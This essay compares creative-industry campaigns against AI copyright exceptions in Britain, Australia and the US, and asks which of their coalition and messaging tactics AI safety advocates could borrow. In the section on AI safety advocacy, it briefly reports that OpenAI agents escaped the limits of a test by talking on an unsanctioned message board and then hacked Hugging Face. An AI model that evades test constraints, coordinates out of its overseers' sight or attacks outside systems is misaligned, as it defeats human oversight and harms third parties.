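# How creative-industry campaigns beat AI company lobbying, and which of their tactics suit AI safety policy

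## What the creative campaigns fought over and what they won

On 18 March 2026 the British government stopped backing its own plan for AI and copyright. The plan, published in December 2024, would have let companies train AI models on copyright works without asking, unless the owner had objected. Writers, musicians, actors, publishers and newspapers had campaigned against it for more than a year. In *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, ministers acknowledged that the great majority of the creative industries had rejected the plan, and said the government "no longer has a preferred option".

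This was the most visible in a series of contests between creative industries and AI companies that began in 2023. Australia's government turned down a similar change to its law in October 2025, and in the United States rightsholders have mainly gone to court. Other campaigners, who want binding rules on the most capable AI systems because they fear very large harms, have been lobbying against many of the same companies and see the creative campaigns as a model. Whether they should copy them depends partly on what the creative campaigns asked for and how much of it governments granted.

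### Why training a model involves copying

A generative AI model, which produces text, images or music, starts as a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on huge amounts of existing material. For a text model, the training software feeds in the start of a sentence, the network predicts the next word, and the software adjusts the weights to make later predictions more accurate. After billions of examples, the network can write fluent text.

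Developers take most of this material from the internet, either with crawlers (programs that visit web pages and download them) or from datasets assembled by others. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published with the March statement, lists several points at which somebody copies the works: when a compiler gathers them into a dataset, when the developer downloads them, and often again when the developer cleans and compresses them. It is harder to determine whether the finished model still contains copies, and courts have reached different conclusions about different models. A Munich court treated song lyrics in the output of an OpenAI model as evidence that the model had memorised them. The High Court in London found no evidence that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained Getty Images' pictures, a ruling that was under appeal in March.

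Copying matters here because UK law lets a work's author, or whoever has taken over the rights, decide who may copy it, distribute it, perform it in public or put it online. Copyright protects only the particular words, notes or images, so anyone may use the facts and ideas. A company that wants to copy a protected work in the UK needs a licence, meaning permission on agreed terms and usually for payment, unless an exception applies. Parliament has written exceptions for purposes such as quotation, news reporting and teaching.

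A text and data mining exception lets people copy protected works for computer analysis, including AI training, without the owner's permission. Britain has had one since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. The EU has a wider one that lets companies train on any work they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder opts out. For online works, the opt-out must be in a form that software can read. The rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright, often a publisher, label or studio rather than the artist. The US has no equivalent exception, so companies there rely on fair use, a defence that judges assess case by case, partly by asking whether the copying harms the market for the original.

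### The four options

An earlier British government had wanted to go further than the EU. It initially decided on an exception for any commercial purpose with no opt-out at all, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya recalled in *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), and then gave the idea up. The consultation of December 2024, the UK government's *Copyright and AI* (2024), asked the public to choose between four courses:

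- **Option 0:** leave the law as it stands.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in every case.
- **Option 2:** create a broad exception with few or no restrictions and no opt-out.
- **Option 3:** create a broad exception with an opt-out, along with measures to make developers more open about their training material.

Ministers said they preferred option 3, but only 3 per cent of respondents supported it. Most chose option 1. Many of those respondents were content with copyright law itself but wanted help enforcing it, above all a rule requiring AI developers to disclose what they had trained on. The creative side was therefore defending an existing law while asking for a new one.

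### Why creators called the opt-out unworkable

The usual way to opt out today is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. It protects only the copies of a work on that website. Rasin (2025), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, gave the example of an artist who opts out on a personal website but whose pictures can still be collected from Instagram. This was also the first objection raised by Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive who became one of the plan's most persistent critics. His essay *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) called it impossible to opt out the "downstream" copies of a work. In a blog version, he invited musicians to try it with their own music, then listed where his had ended up over the years: MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Facebook, Spotify, two publishing companies,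 and recordings by other groups.

The alternative is to attach the objection to each file as metadata, which is information stored in the file itself. Rasin pointed out that anyone can remove metadata and that the method does not work for text.

Developers cannot remove a work from a model that has already trained on it, as the Copyright Alliance, an American rightsholders' group, emphasised in *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don't Work*. A late opt-out therefore protects the work only from later models. Blocking crawlers can also cost money. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that accompanied the March report, UK government officials conceded that some websites must admit certain crawlers to appear in search results, and cannot always tell a search crawler from a training one.

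All of this falls hardest on people working alone. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for writers, illustrators, photographers and others, told the government that individuals with large bodies of work would find opting out impossible. UK Music, which represents the music industry, also objected on principle that consent "must be obtained, never assumed", an objection that no improvement in the software would resolve.

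AI developers also attacked option 3, the government's compromise, but their disagreement with rightsholders was over how many people would opt out. If opting out were easy, owners of the most valuable works would do it, and the exception would give developers little that they lack today, as several large AI firms predicted. If it were hard, most works would stay available, anyone trying to sell a licence would be "competing with free", as rightsholders put it, and option 3 would in practice become option 2. Officials admitted that they could not say which would happen. The two objections cannot both be fully right, but together they left the compromise with very few defenders, which probably made it easier for ministers to drop it.

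### Who stood on each side

The creative side included trade bodies such as the Publishers Association, the News Media Association and the BPI (the record labels' association), the unions Equity and the Musicians' Union, and thousands of individuals. Ministers value the creative industries at £146 billion a year, against about £12 billion for the AI sector, but £62 billion of the larger figure is software and computer services, a category that includes AI companies.

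The campaigns' opponents were AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; the trade association techUK; and the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies. Google supported a modified option 3, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued for option 2. The whole group argued that companies train models where the rules are clear and permissive, so Britain would lose that work and the accompanying investment in data centres if its rules were strict. A trade body warned in a statement carried by Wired-Gov in March 2026 that Britain could end up mainly a market for models built elsewhere. The Startup Coalition added that large firms can train in America but small British ones often cannot. That is the strongest part of the industry's case. Officials found the evidence on investment in general limited, and doubted that an exception would decide where many firms locate.

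### The results so far

The table lists results in copyright and training-data law. Its entries for Australia and the United States follow the survey of other countries in the government's March report.

| Country | What campaigners asked for | What they got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No exception for AI training; licences in every case; a legal duty to disclose training data | Ministers dropped the opt-out as their preference in March 2026, and existing copyright law stays in force | A promise never to introduce an exception; the disclosure duty; UK copyright rules for models trained abroad |
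| Australia | No text and data mining exception | The government announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce one | New protections: the government offered further work with both sectors |
| US | Permission and payment for works used in training, mostly through lawsuits | A California law, in force since January 2026, requiring developers to publish a summary of their training datasets | A settled answer on fair use, with over 70 copyright cases reportedly begun by March 2026 |

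The American row fits least well. There was no single proposal to defeat, and California's law also covers patents, trade marks and where data comes from more generally, so the creative campaigns probably don't deserve all the credit for it.

Britain's result is the one most often called a victory, but campaigners were cautious about the word. Mandy Hill, president of the Publishers Association, used it in Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026), but warned that ministers had not ruled out unlicensed training. Newton-Rex told the same outlet that the announcement was only a delay. The announcement's text supports their caution. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), had urged the government to rule out the opt-out altogether. The government declined, as the law firm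 Slaughter and May noted in *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal on copyright* (2026). Ministers are still considering a narrower exception for science and research, and a broad one that would require developers to pay a levy.

Copyright is territorial, and officials wrote in the impact assessment that they knew of no frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) being trained in British data centres. The law that the campaigners defended therefore does not govern most of the copying they objected to. Ministers refused to extend the law to imported models because they feared that companies would withhold those models from British users. The existing law matters more to smaller firms that adapt existing models in Britain, and to publishers and labels who want to sell those firms licences.

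The lack of a disclosure duty weakens even that. A novelist who cannot find out whether a company used a particular book cannot sue or bargain over it with much confidence. Technology companies accepted openness in general but wanted disclosure to be voluntary and in broad terms. They argued that listing every work would be expensive, would expose trade secrets, and would often be impossible where several people hold rights in one item. The campaign had stopped a change in the law, but it did not win the new law it wanted because ministers chose to develop "best practice" with industry first.

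### Britain at the end of 2026

The March statement promised a summer consultation on digital replicas (AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness), a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content with an interim report in the autumn, a review of the tools creators have for controlling their work online, and a working group for independent creators. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a place at Cabinet. World IP Review covered the appointment in *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* (2026). By August Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, had appealed to Burnham in a music magazine article, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026).

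Ministers addressed disclosure again on 27 August, when they responded to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*. The petition asked for a statutory duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. It had passed 10,000 signatures, the number that obliges the government to respond. Ministers agreed that transparency can help rightsholders. They said they would consider a statutory duty within the review they had announced in March, and would not change copyright law until they were confident that a change was workable. The petition then had 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of what it needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

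On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She first asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after the reshuffling of departments. She also asked when the replica consultation would start, whether the labelling report would still arrive in the autumn, and when the review of creators' tools would appear. She wanted answers by 30 October, but no published reply had been found by early December.

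Performers grew impatient too, and on 30 November Equity released an open letter calling for "personality rights" against unauthorised replicas, signed by Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench among others, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Britain has no specific right of this kind, but existing laws cover some cases, so the letter overstates the problem when it claims that no protections exist at present.

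### What AI safety advocates want

AI safety advocacy means organised efforts to win frontier-risk policy through lobbying, public campaigning or protest. Frontier-risk policy means rules meant to prevent very large harms from frontier AI. Advocates usually demand mandatory testing, compulsory incident reporting and limits on training. Some worry most about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. Others worry more about nearer dangers, such as AI systems that break into computer networks.

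A letter from another Commons committee chair gives a fair idea of the agenda. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about it in September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules apply to such incidents, how confident the government was that developers test their systems properly before release, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering legal requirements.

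Later that month, Narayan (2026) replied to a different committee's letter on AI regulation that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Creators who asked for a disclosure duty had received much the same answer in August. While ministers consider their options, creators still have copyright law, whereas safety advocates have the companies' voluntary commitments.

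## How competing creative groups stayed together

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is often not enough to make people organise. When a campaign wins a better law for an industry, everyone in the industry benefits, including those who did nothing to help. A self-interested member therefore has reason to contribute only if its own share of the gain exceeds the cost. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of a farmer whose association lobbies for a tariff. The farmer gets the higher price with or without paying dues, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. Economists call benefiting without contributing "free riding".

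Members of the creative industries are also often opponents. Labels and songwriters compete for shares of the same royalties, and authors bargain against publishers over contracts. In 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors spent months on strike, partly to restrict the use of AI to write scripts and reproduce actors' likenesses, according to University of Melbourne researchers. Yet most of these groups eventually signed the same statements about AI and copyright.

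### Whose share is large enough

No single contribution guarantees a win. A member deciding whether to pay should multiply its gain from winning by how much its contribution raises the chance of winning, then compare the result with the cost.

Whether a campaign is worth funding depends on who is deciding, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a text and data mining exception would cost the creative industries £200 million in lost licence fees, and that every £50,000 spent on campaigning raises the chance of stopping it by one percentage point. A large publisher would bear a twentieth of the loss, and an illustrator would lose £500. Suppose also that a frontier-risk law would cut each citizen's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a thousand, that a citizen worried about extinction risk values that reduction at £2,000, and that every £50,000 spent campaigning for the law raises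 its chance of passing by one percentage point.

| Who | Gain from winning | Contribution | Added chance of winning | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large publisher | £10,000,000 | £50,000 | 1 in 100 | £100,000 |
| Illustrator | £500 | £100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1p |
| Citizen | £2,000 | £100 | 1 in 50,000 | 4p |

The publisher should pay for lobbying even if nobody else does. The illustrator and the citizen should keep their money, although the citizen has four times as much at stake as the illustrator. On these figures, the law would be worth £140 billion across a country of 70 million people, 700 times the creative industries' gain, but no individual would gain enough to justify paying for lobbying. The publisher's interest is concentrated, which means it matters a lot to a few organised parties, while the citizen's is diffuse and matters a little, or to an uncertain degree, to everybody.

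Real industries can be just as lopsided. UC San Diego's *Collective Action* lecture slides use the example of the American sugar programme, which keeps the domestic price above the world price. On the slides' assumptions, the programme costs each consumer about $10 and is worth about $73.5 million to each of 17 large Florida plantations. Those 17 have good reason to lobby even if the country's nearly 13,000 other growers contribute nothing.

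The illustrator does better than the citizen because the publisher's money protects the illustrator too. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", meaning that the party with most to gain pays and the smaller ones get the result free. Rivals such as a label and a songwriter can also end up on the same side, because an exception would remove the need for a licence from either of them and leave no licence fees to argue over.

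### Organisations that already existed

Large groups can also organise by offering selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors suffer. Econlib describes Olson's example of the Illinois Farm Bureau, which attracted members by selling farmers cheap car insurance and lobbied for subsidies as a by-product.

Collecting societies work in much the same way. A collecting society licenses many owners' works together, collects the fees and pays them out. Songwriters join to be paid when radio stations play their songs, and the society also employs lobbyists. APRA AMCOS, which does this for music in Australia and New Zealand, represents more than 128,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers. Unions and trade associations also recruit mainly through their everyday services to members. Nobody had to persuade the illustrator to spend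 £100 on fighting a copyright exception, because the illustrator's association already existed.

Many of these bodies also belonged to federations. The unions and other groups in the Creators' Rights Alliance have over 500,000 individual members. The British Copyright Council's members include publishers' associations, the media union Bectu, photographers and collecting societies. Federations reduce a very large group to a few dozen officials, who can meet regularly, notice who is not helping and apply some social pressure. The member organisations had also been arguing about copyright for years before generative AI appeared, so each knew where the others would not give way.

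### The Australian campaign, 2022 to 2025

*Anatomy of a campaign*, about the Australian campaign, gives the fullest account of how such a coalition worked. Nicholas Pickard, who runs government relations at APRA AMCOS and helped run the campaign, wrote it about a week after the campaign won. He is a good source on who did what but a weaker one on why the government decided as it did.

Australian creative groups at first complained about AI separately. In December 2022, visual artists accused AI image apps of stealing their work. In mid-2023, organisations from music, screen, literature, publishing, visual arts and news media held what Pickard calls the first creative industry roundtable on AI. They wrote to the attorney-general and signed a joint public statement calling for developers to train only on legally obtained data and to be open about their models' inputs and outputs. That September,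 reports that the Books3 dataset contained pirated Australian books gave writers and publishers a grievance of their own.

By the end of 2023 the then attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, had set up a Copyright and AI Reference Group of creative bodies, technology companies and academics to advise the government. Pickard presents this as a result of the campaigners' early work. Dreyfus (2023), in *Copyright and AI reference group to be established*, credited his copyright roundtables, to which more than 50 organisations had contributed that year. The two accounts are compatible, but the government was already partly receptive to the creative groups' campaign.

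An alliance of 22 creative organisations welcomed the reference group in a statement published by the Australian Society of Authors. The signatories included associations of record labels, songwriters, book publishers, authors, screenwriters and film companies, along with News Corp Australia. They said they represented 5.9 per cent of the country's workforce. The reference group gave the alliance a practical reason to stay together, because the alliance's members would sit opposite technology companies for years and officials would notice if they contradicted each other.

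The groups then gathered shared evidence. APRA AMCOS commissioned a survey from Goldmedia, the consultancy that GEMA, the German music collecting society, and its French counterpart SACEM also used for a study of AI and music. According to APRA AMCOS's *AI and Music*, 97 per cent of the 4,274 members who responded in May and June 2024 wanted policymakers to pay more attention to AI and copyright, and 82 per cent feared that AI could stop them making a living from music. Goldmedia estimated that AI put 23 per cent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, a cumulative loss of A$519 million.

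Those figures may be skewed, because members who worried about AI were probably more likely to answer and the estimate left out any payments that AI companies might make to creators. But other organisations could also quote the report, and Pickard counts more than 400 news articles about it worldwide. Authors, screenwriters and visual artists contributed their own research.

Pickard puts most weight on sharing credit. Organisations exchanged information, coordinated their meetings with ministers, kept to the same message and acknowledged each other's work. He admits that this does not produce the headlines "that impress boards". This is a free-rider problem inside the coalition, because every director is tempted to claim the victory to show members what their fees bought. Pickard also mentions "attempts to divide us" and "inevitable tensions" but describes neither, so his account is of limited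 help in understanding how the groups settled their disagreements.

In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's main economic adviser, suggested a copyright exception for AI training. Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, had been arguing for one on television and at the National Press Club. The creative groups campaigned against it together, members of the public rang radio stations to object, and on 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. When the commission published its final report in December, ARIA (2025), the record labels' association, welcomed it as confirming that Australia needed no new exceptions.

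It is uncertain how much of this the coalition caused. In the Attorney-General's Department's *ABC Radio Interview*, recorded the morning after the decision, Rowland said the government had been clear "from the outset" that it would not weaken copyright. If so, the campaign only confirmed a decision that ministers had already made. Her interviewer was unconvinced and asked why the government had let the argument run for more than two months. The delay suggests that ministers at least wanted to see how the argument went. Pickard also points to 2016, when a broad copyright coalition defeated earlier Productivity Commission proposals. Two wins against the same opponent are better evidence than one, although the coalition was defending existing law both times.

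### Statements that everyone could sign

British groups joined together later and more hurriedly. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition launched on 16 December 2024, just before the government opened its consultation. *Creative Rights In AI Coalition call on UK government to protect copyright* (Moore, 2024) lists 41 founding organisations. The Society of Authors and the Association of Authors' Agents joined alongside the Publishers Association and Pan Macmillan, and PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, joined alongside the record labels' BPI. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, was also a founder, but the list includes no actors' union.

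The three principles they agreed on, published in the Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Principles and Statement*, ask very little of the members:

- **Copyright and licensing.** The law already gives owners exclusive rights over their works, and a market in licences can grow if AI developers respect those rights.
- **Transparency.** Owners need to know whether and how developers use their works.
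- **Growth.** Strong copyright will help both the creative industries and AI.

The first principle restates existing law and the third is a prediction. Only the second would require anything new, and the founders did not specify what developers would have to disclose or how. They also left out the subjects on which members disagree, such as how publishers and authors should split AI income, what price would be fair, and whether a writer can refuse a deal the publisher wants to sign. The principles gave members a common position without requiring anyone to concede anything to a rival, though a critic might call them empty.

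By December 2025 the Creative Rights in AI Coalition had more than 70 members, including some AI businesses, and its demands had become more specific. In its *written evidence (AIC0001)* to the Lords committee, it said that transparency would probably need legislation and that firms deploying models in Britain should follow British law wherever they train. It said the Creative Content Exchange, a government proposal for a marketplace in creative works, could help, but that rightsholders must "remain free to license their works in whatever manner they see fit". Under that condition, neither the government nor other members could dictate how a member licenses its work.

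The main American coalition, the Human Artistry Campaign, took a similar approach. It began in 2023, and the Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft* lists its seven principles. The most concrete are that developers need permission from all rightsholders to use works, voices and likenesses, and that governments should create no new exemptions. Others are close to truisms, such as the principle that human-created works will continue to matter. Members include the Recording Industry Association of America, the National Music Publishers' Association and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Nearly 800 creators backed the coalition's January 2026 campaign against unlicensed training.

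The Creators Coalition on AI, which 18 artists including the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne launched in December 2025, asks for more. It has four "pillars":

- transparency, consent and payment for the use of content and data
- job protection and plans for people whose work changes
- guardrails against misuse and deepfakes
- keeping humans central to creative work

The second of these is partly a demand on the studios that employ the members. The Copyright Alliance names performers and the unions of actors, writers, directors and film crews as backers, but no studios. That probably isn't an accident, since studios and actors can agree more easily that AI companies should pay for what they use than that studios should protect jobs.

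### Where licensing divides them

Licensing is the coalitions' shared answer to AI, but it is also the issue most likely to split them. AI developers need large quantities of material and prefer to negotiate as few deals as possible, which favours publishers and labels with big catalogues over individual illustrators. Copyright Agency (2025), the Australian collecting society for text and images, described a market in which large publishers "that hold masses of content" sell licences directly while collective schemes are available for others. Collective schemes also tend to start with companies. In March 2026 Copyright Agency reported that British publishers were being invited to join the first stage of a new collective licence for generative AI. Licensing money goes first to the rightsholder, whose contract with the artist determines how much the artist receives.

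The record labels show how quickly interests can change. Universal and Warner had sued AI music companies for copying their recordings. In late 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner with both Udio and Suno, and they agreed to license music for new AI services planned for 2026. Meanwhile, other campaigners were running "Say No to Suno", which the Copyright Alliance mentioned in its survey of creators' campaigns. The labels broke no promise, because the coalitions had always asked for licensing, not a ban. But an artist who had joined because they wanted no part in AI might reasonably feel that the campaign had won something they had not asked for.

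Artists do not agree among themselves either. More than half of those in the APRA AMCOS survey thought AI could assist human creativity. The screen composer Caitlin Yeo called the idea of companies training on her music without consent "horrifying", while Kingdon Chapple-Wilson, a songwriter who performs as Kings, said he did not really see a downside to AI in music. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that 88 per cent of respondents on the British consultation's online portal wanted licences in every case, and that 86 per cent of creators in a survey by the software company Adobe already used generative AI. The two surveys covered different people, and Adobe sells AI tools, but many creators probably both want licensing and use AI. A demand for "permission and payment" suits them better than opposition to AI would.

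It suits authors less if they want no AI company to use their books, paid or unpaid. In Rowland's radio interview, the presenter asked twice whether such authors could prevent that use. Rowland replied that the Copyright Act offers some ways to do so, that people dispute how clear they are, and that the reference group was looking at the issue. The Human Artistry Campaign insists on the right to refuse, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft*.

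Licensing affects creators differently depending on the kind of licence. Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG 'Copyright and AI Consultation Paper'* (2025) distinguishes between direct licences, voluntary collective licences (which a society sells for the many owners who authorise it) and statutory licences (which owners cannot refuse). A well-known novelist or a large label would lose bargaining power under a statutory licence, but an obscure photographer whom no AI company would approach might earn money they would not otherwise get.

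Australia faced this question in practice in 2026. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in July that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including over its price. By September the press was reporting that ministers were considering a safe harbour, which would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals with rightsholders. News Media Alliance (2026) and other rightsholders' groups wrote to Albanese on 19 October that this would amount to an exception "in all but name". The version based on a number of deals would be especially hard on individuals, because a developer could sign with a few large companies and gain protection against everybody else. Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of American creative trade groups, objected in November to statutory licences and licensing quotas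 as well.

The October 2025 decision has not settled the matter, and the coalition has so far held. In NAVA's *Australian creator groups send clear message to Government*, a joint statement, the coalition's members said they were ready to make licensing deals but opposed any "copyright carve-out". In July, APRA AMCOS had led a delegation to Parliament with an open letter carrying more than 7,000 signatures, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations* (2026). In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), published in late November, APRA AMCOS welcomed a parliamentary committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. The government had published no draft law by early November. A draft that specified payments would test the coalition harder, because each member could then work out what it would receive.

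### What AI safety groups have instead of members

AI safety groups have hardly any of the financial ties that held creative groups together. Frontier-risk policy would protect few people's incomes in the way that copyright protects a songwriter's. The AI researchers who worry most about extinction risk are often paid by the companies that the policy would regulate. No safety group provides a service as useful to its supporters as royalty payments are to musicians, so none can fund its lobbying through such a service.

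People campaign on the issue anyway, which makes sense in Olson's calculation if they count the benefits to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists motives other than self-interest among the explanations for collective action in large groups. In the invented example, the citizen's £100 returned 4p, but it would return £2.8 million if the citizen counted the benefit to all 70 million people. People should therefore give a great deal if they care about strangers and believe the numbers, and nothing otherwise. Movements that depend on this motive tend to have a few very committed supporters.

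AI safety groups also depend on wealthy donors. The largest source of money for AI safety work has been Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Such donors play the part of the large publisher, paying for work that benefits everybody else. Their money can be plentiful and arrive faster than membership fees, but a donor may change priorities, whereas a publisher will keep paying as long as its business is under threat. A safety group also cannot tell a minister that it represents 128,000 members or 5.9 per cent of the workforce.

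Safety groups can still copy some parts of the creative model. They could agree on a short list of principles that avoids their disagreements, commission research that all of them can use, and share the credit. These steps cost little, and a dozen small organisations can do them as well as a large collecting society. The paying membership is much harder to copy. The closest safety equivalent to a publisher may be a firm that sells testing of AI models, since a law requiring tests would bring it customers. For now, though, its customers are mostly AI developers.

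## Theft, fairness and extinction as campaign messages

The creative coalitions wrote their principles for ministers and for one another, but they needed a shorter message for the public. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the British government's consultation, newspapers across the country printed the same cover with the slogan "Make It Fair". The text underneath accused the government of changing the law so that big technology companies could use British creative work "without our permission or payment". In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, the American coalition, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which had a similar message.

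| Part of the message | Make It Fair | Stealing Isn't Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| A known wrong | Taking work without permission or payment | Theft |
| A culprit | Big technology companies, and the ministers helping them | Some of the biggest technology companies |
| A victim | Britain's creative industries | American artists, writers and performers |
| A remedy | Keep copyright law, and make companies ask and pay | License the work, as some AI companies already do |
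| Money | Industries worth more than £120 billion a year | Jobs, growth and exports |
| A disclaimer | AI and the creative industries can both prosper | Advanced AI is compatible with creators' rights |

### How the slogans worked

The legal dispute was about a text and data mining exception with an opt-out, a subject that would interest few people. The slogans instead described something familiar, one person taking another's work without paying, so campaigners could get readers to object without explaining crawlers, datasets or weights.

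British campaigners blamed ministers as well as technology companies, which was useful because ministers had the power to drop the plan. More than 1,000 musicians did the same with a silent album released on the day of the newspaper covers. Its track titles, in order, read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies".

The campaigns presented the victims as people the audience already liked, such as songwriters. This was slightly misleading, since labels and publishers would get a good part of any licensing money. But songwriters had a real interest at stake, and they are easier to sympathise with than catalogue owners.

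"Ask and pay" is a short remedy, and existing law already tended to support it. When told that licensing was impossible, campaigners could name AI companies that had already signed licences. They could also keep the slogan free of the hard questions on which coalition members disagreed.

The £120 billion figure made the case sound like economic policy, when ministers might otherwise have heard a plea for charity. But it was the weakest part of the argument, because it was the size of the whole sector and nobody expected a copyright exception to destroy all of it. An estimate of losses, such as the one APRA AMCOS commissioned in Australia, would have been more relevant, but smaller and easier to dispute.

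The disclaimer protected campaigners from the easiest reply, that they were afraid of technology. It was also honest for most of them, who wanted licences rather than a ban.

### Whether training is theft

Copying a book to train an AI model is not theft in the strict legal sense. The Theft Act 1968, which covers England and Wales, defines theft as dishonestly appropriating someone else's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. A novelist whose book a crawler has copied still has the book and still owns the copyright. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), when it declined to treat bootleg Elvis Presley records as stolen goods merely because they infringed copyright. The correct accusation is copyright infringement, and whether training infringes depends on the country.

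The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, goes further and argues that training is generally fair use, because developers copy works to find patterns in them and do not republish them. American courts have allowed comparable copying for search engines and for Google's scans of millions of library books. Copyright has never stopped anyone from studying a work and making something new in the same style. The group fears that a right to forbid analysis would also restrict researchers and artists who use AI tools.

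The group's other objection concerns competition. Suppose a developer needs a million books and publishers charge £500 for each (both figures are invented). The bill would be £500 million. A company that spends £20 billion a year could easily pay that, but a start-up with £30 million could not. Large companies also need fewer licences because they own platforms full of their users' posts. A campaign against big technology companies might therefore shield them from new rivals, while big publishers collect most of the fees.

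Campaigners reply that fair use is an American defence and that American courts have not settled whether it covers AI training. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Calling it "theft" when a company downloads pirated books is close to ordinary usage. Campaigners also reject the comparison with a human student, because a student buys or borrows the book and does not then produce thousands of competing works a day.

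On competition, campaigners point out that free training data also helps large companies, which have the most computing power to exploit it. They see no reason why AI companies, which pay for chips and engineers, should get data for free. Newton-Rex founded a non-profit, Fairly Trained, that certifies models whose developers obtained permission to use their training data, including some from small firms. These models show that licensed training is possible, although Fairly Trained has not certified the most capable text models.

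Much of the competition dispute depends on how licences are priced. A flat fee per work would hurt start-ups, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fears. But collecting societies often charge broadcasters a share of revenue. Under a similar 2 per cent tariff, a firm with £1 million in revenue would pay £20,000 and one with £10 billion would pay £200 million. The competition objection is therefore a good argument against some kinds of licensing, but a weaker one against licensing in general.

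If courts decide that training is lawful, "Stealing Isn't Innovation" will look false, but supporters of "Make It Fair" can still answer that the law is unfair. That makes "Make It Fair" harder to refute, though it is the less angry slogan. No randomised trial seems to have compared the two, so any judgement of their strength rests on the campaigns' results, which also depended heavily on paid lobbyists and well-organised members.

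### Three experiments on AI risk messages

AI safety advocates have fewer victories but better evidence about their messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which covers extinction and comparable catastrophes.

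They used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw fifteen screens, each showing four of the eighteen messages, and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. Across all 15,945 screens, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest score is the number of times people chose a message as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. A score of zero means people chose the message as best and as worst equally often.

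Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least between the three wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and the theme was the worst or second-worst for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

The technique makes people choose between messages, which stops them from calling every message important but means that one must come last. The result shows that Americans found the other messages more compelling, not that the extinction messages moved nobody. Three wordings are also a small sample of what an extinction campaign might write, and the researchers acknowledge this limit of their tests in general. Respondents judged which messages would make them act, without having to act on them, and people are not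 very good at such predictions. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of climate advertisements in which people told researchers that they preferred gentle, polite messages. Among 350,000 Facebook users, however, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better.

The second experiment came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It tested how willing people were to act after reading one of eleven arguments about AI, including surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. On the lab's 100-point index, environmental harm reportedly scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The lab's own account, in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), also ranks environmental harm first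 and extinction last, with job loss well below the environment. More than a quarter of participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

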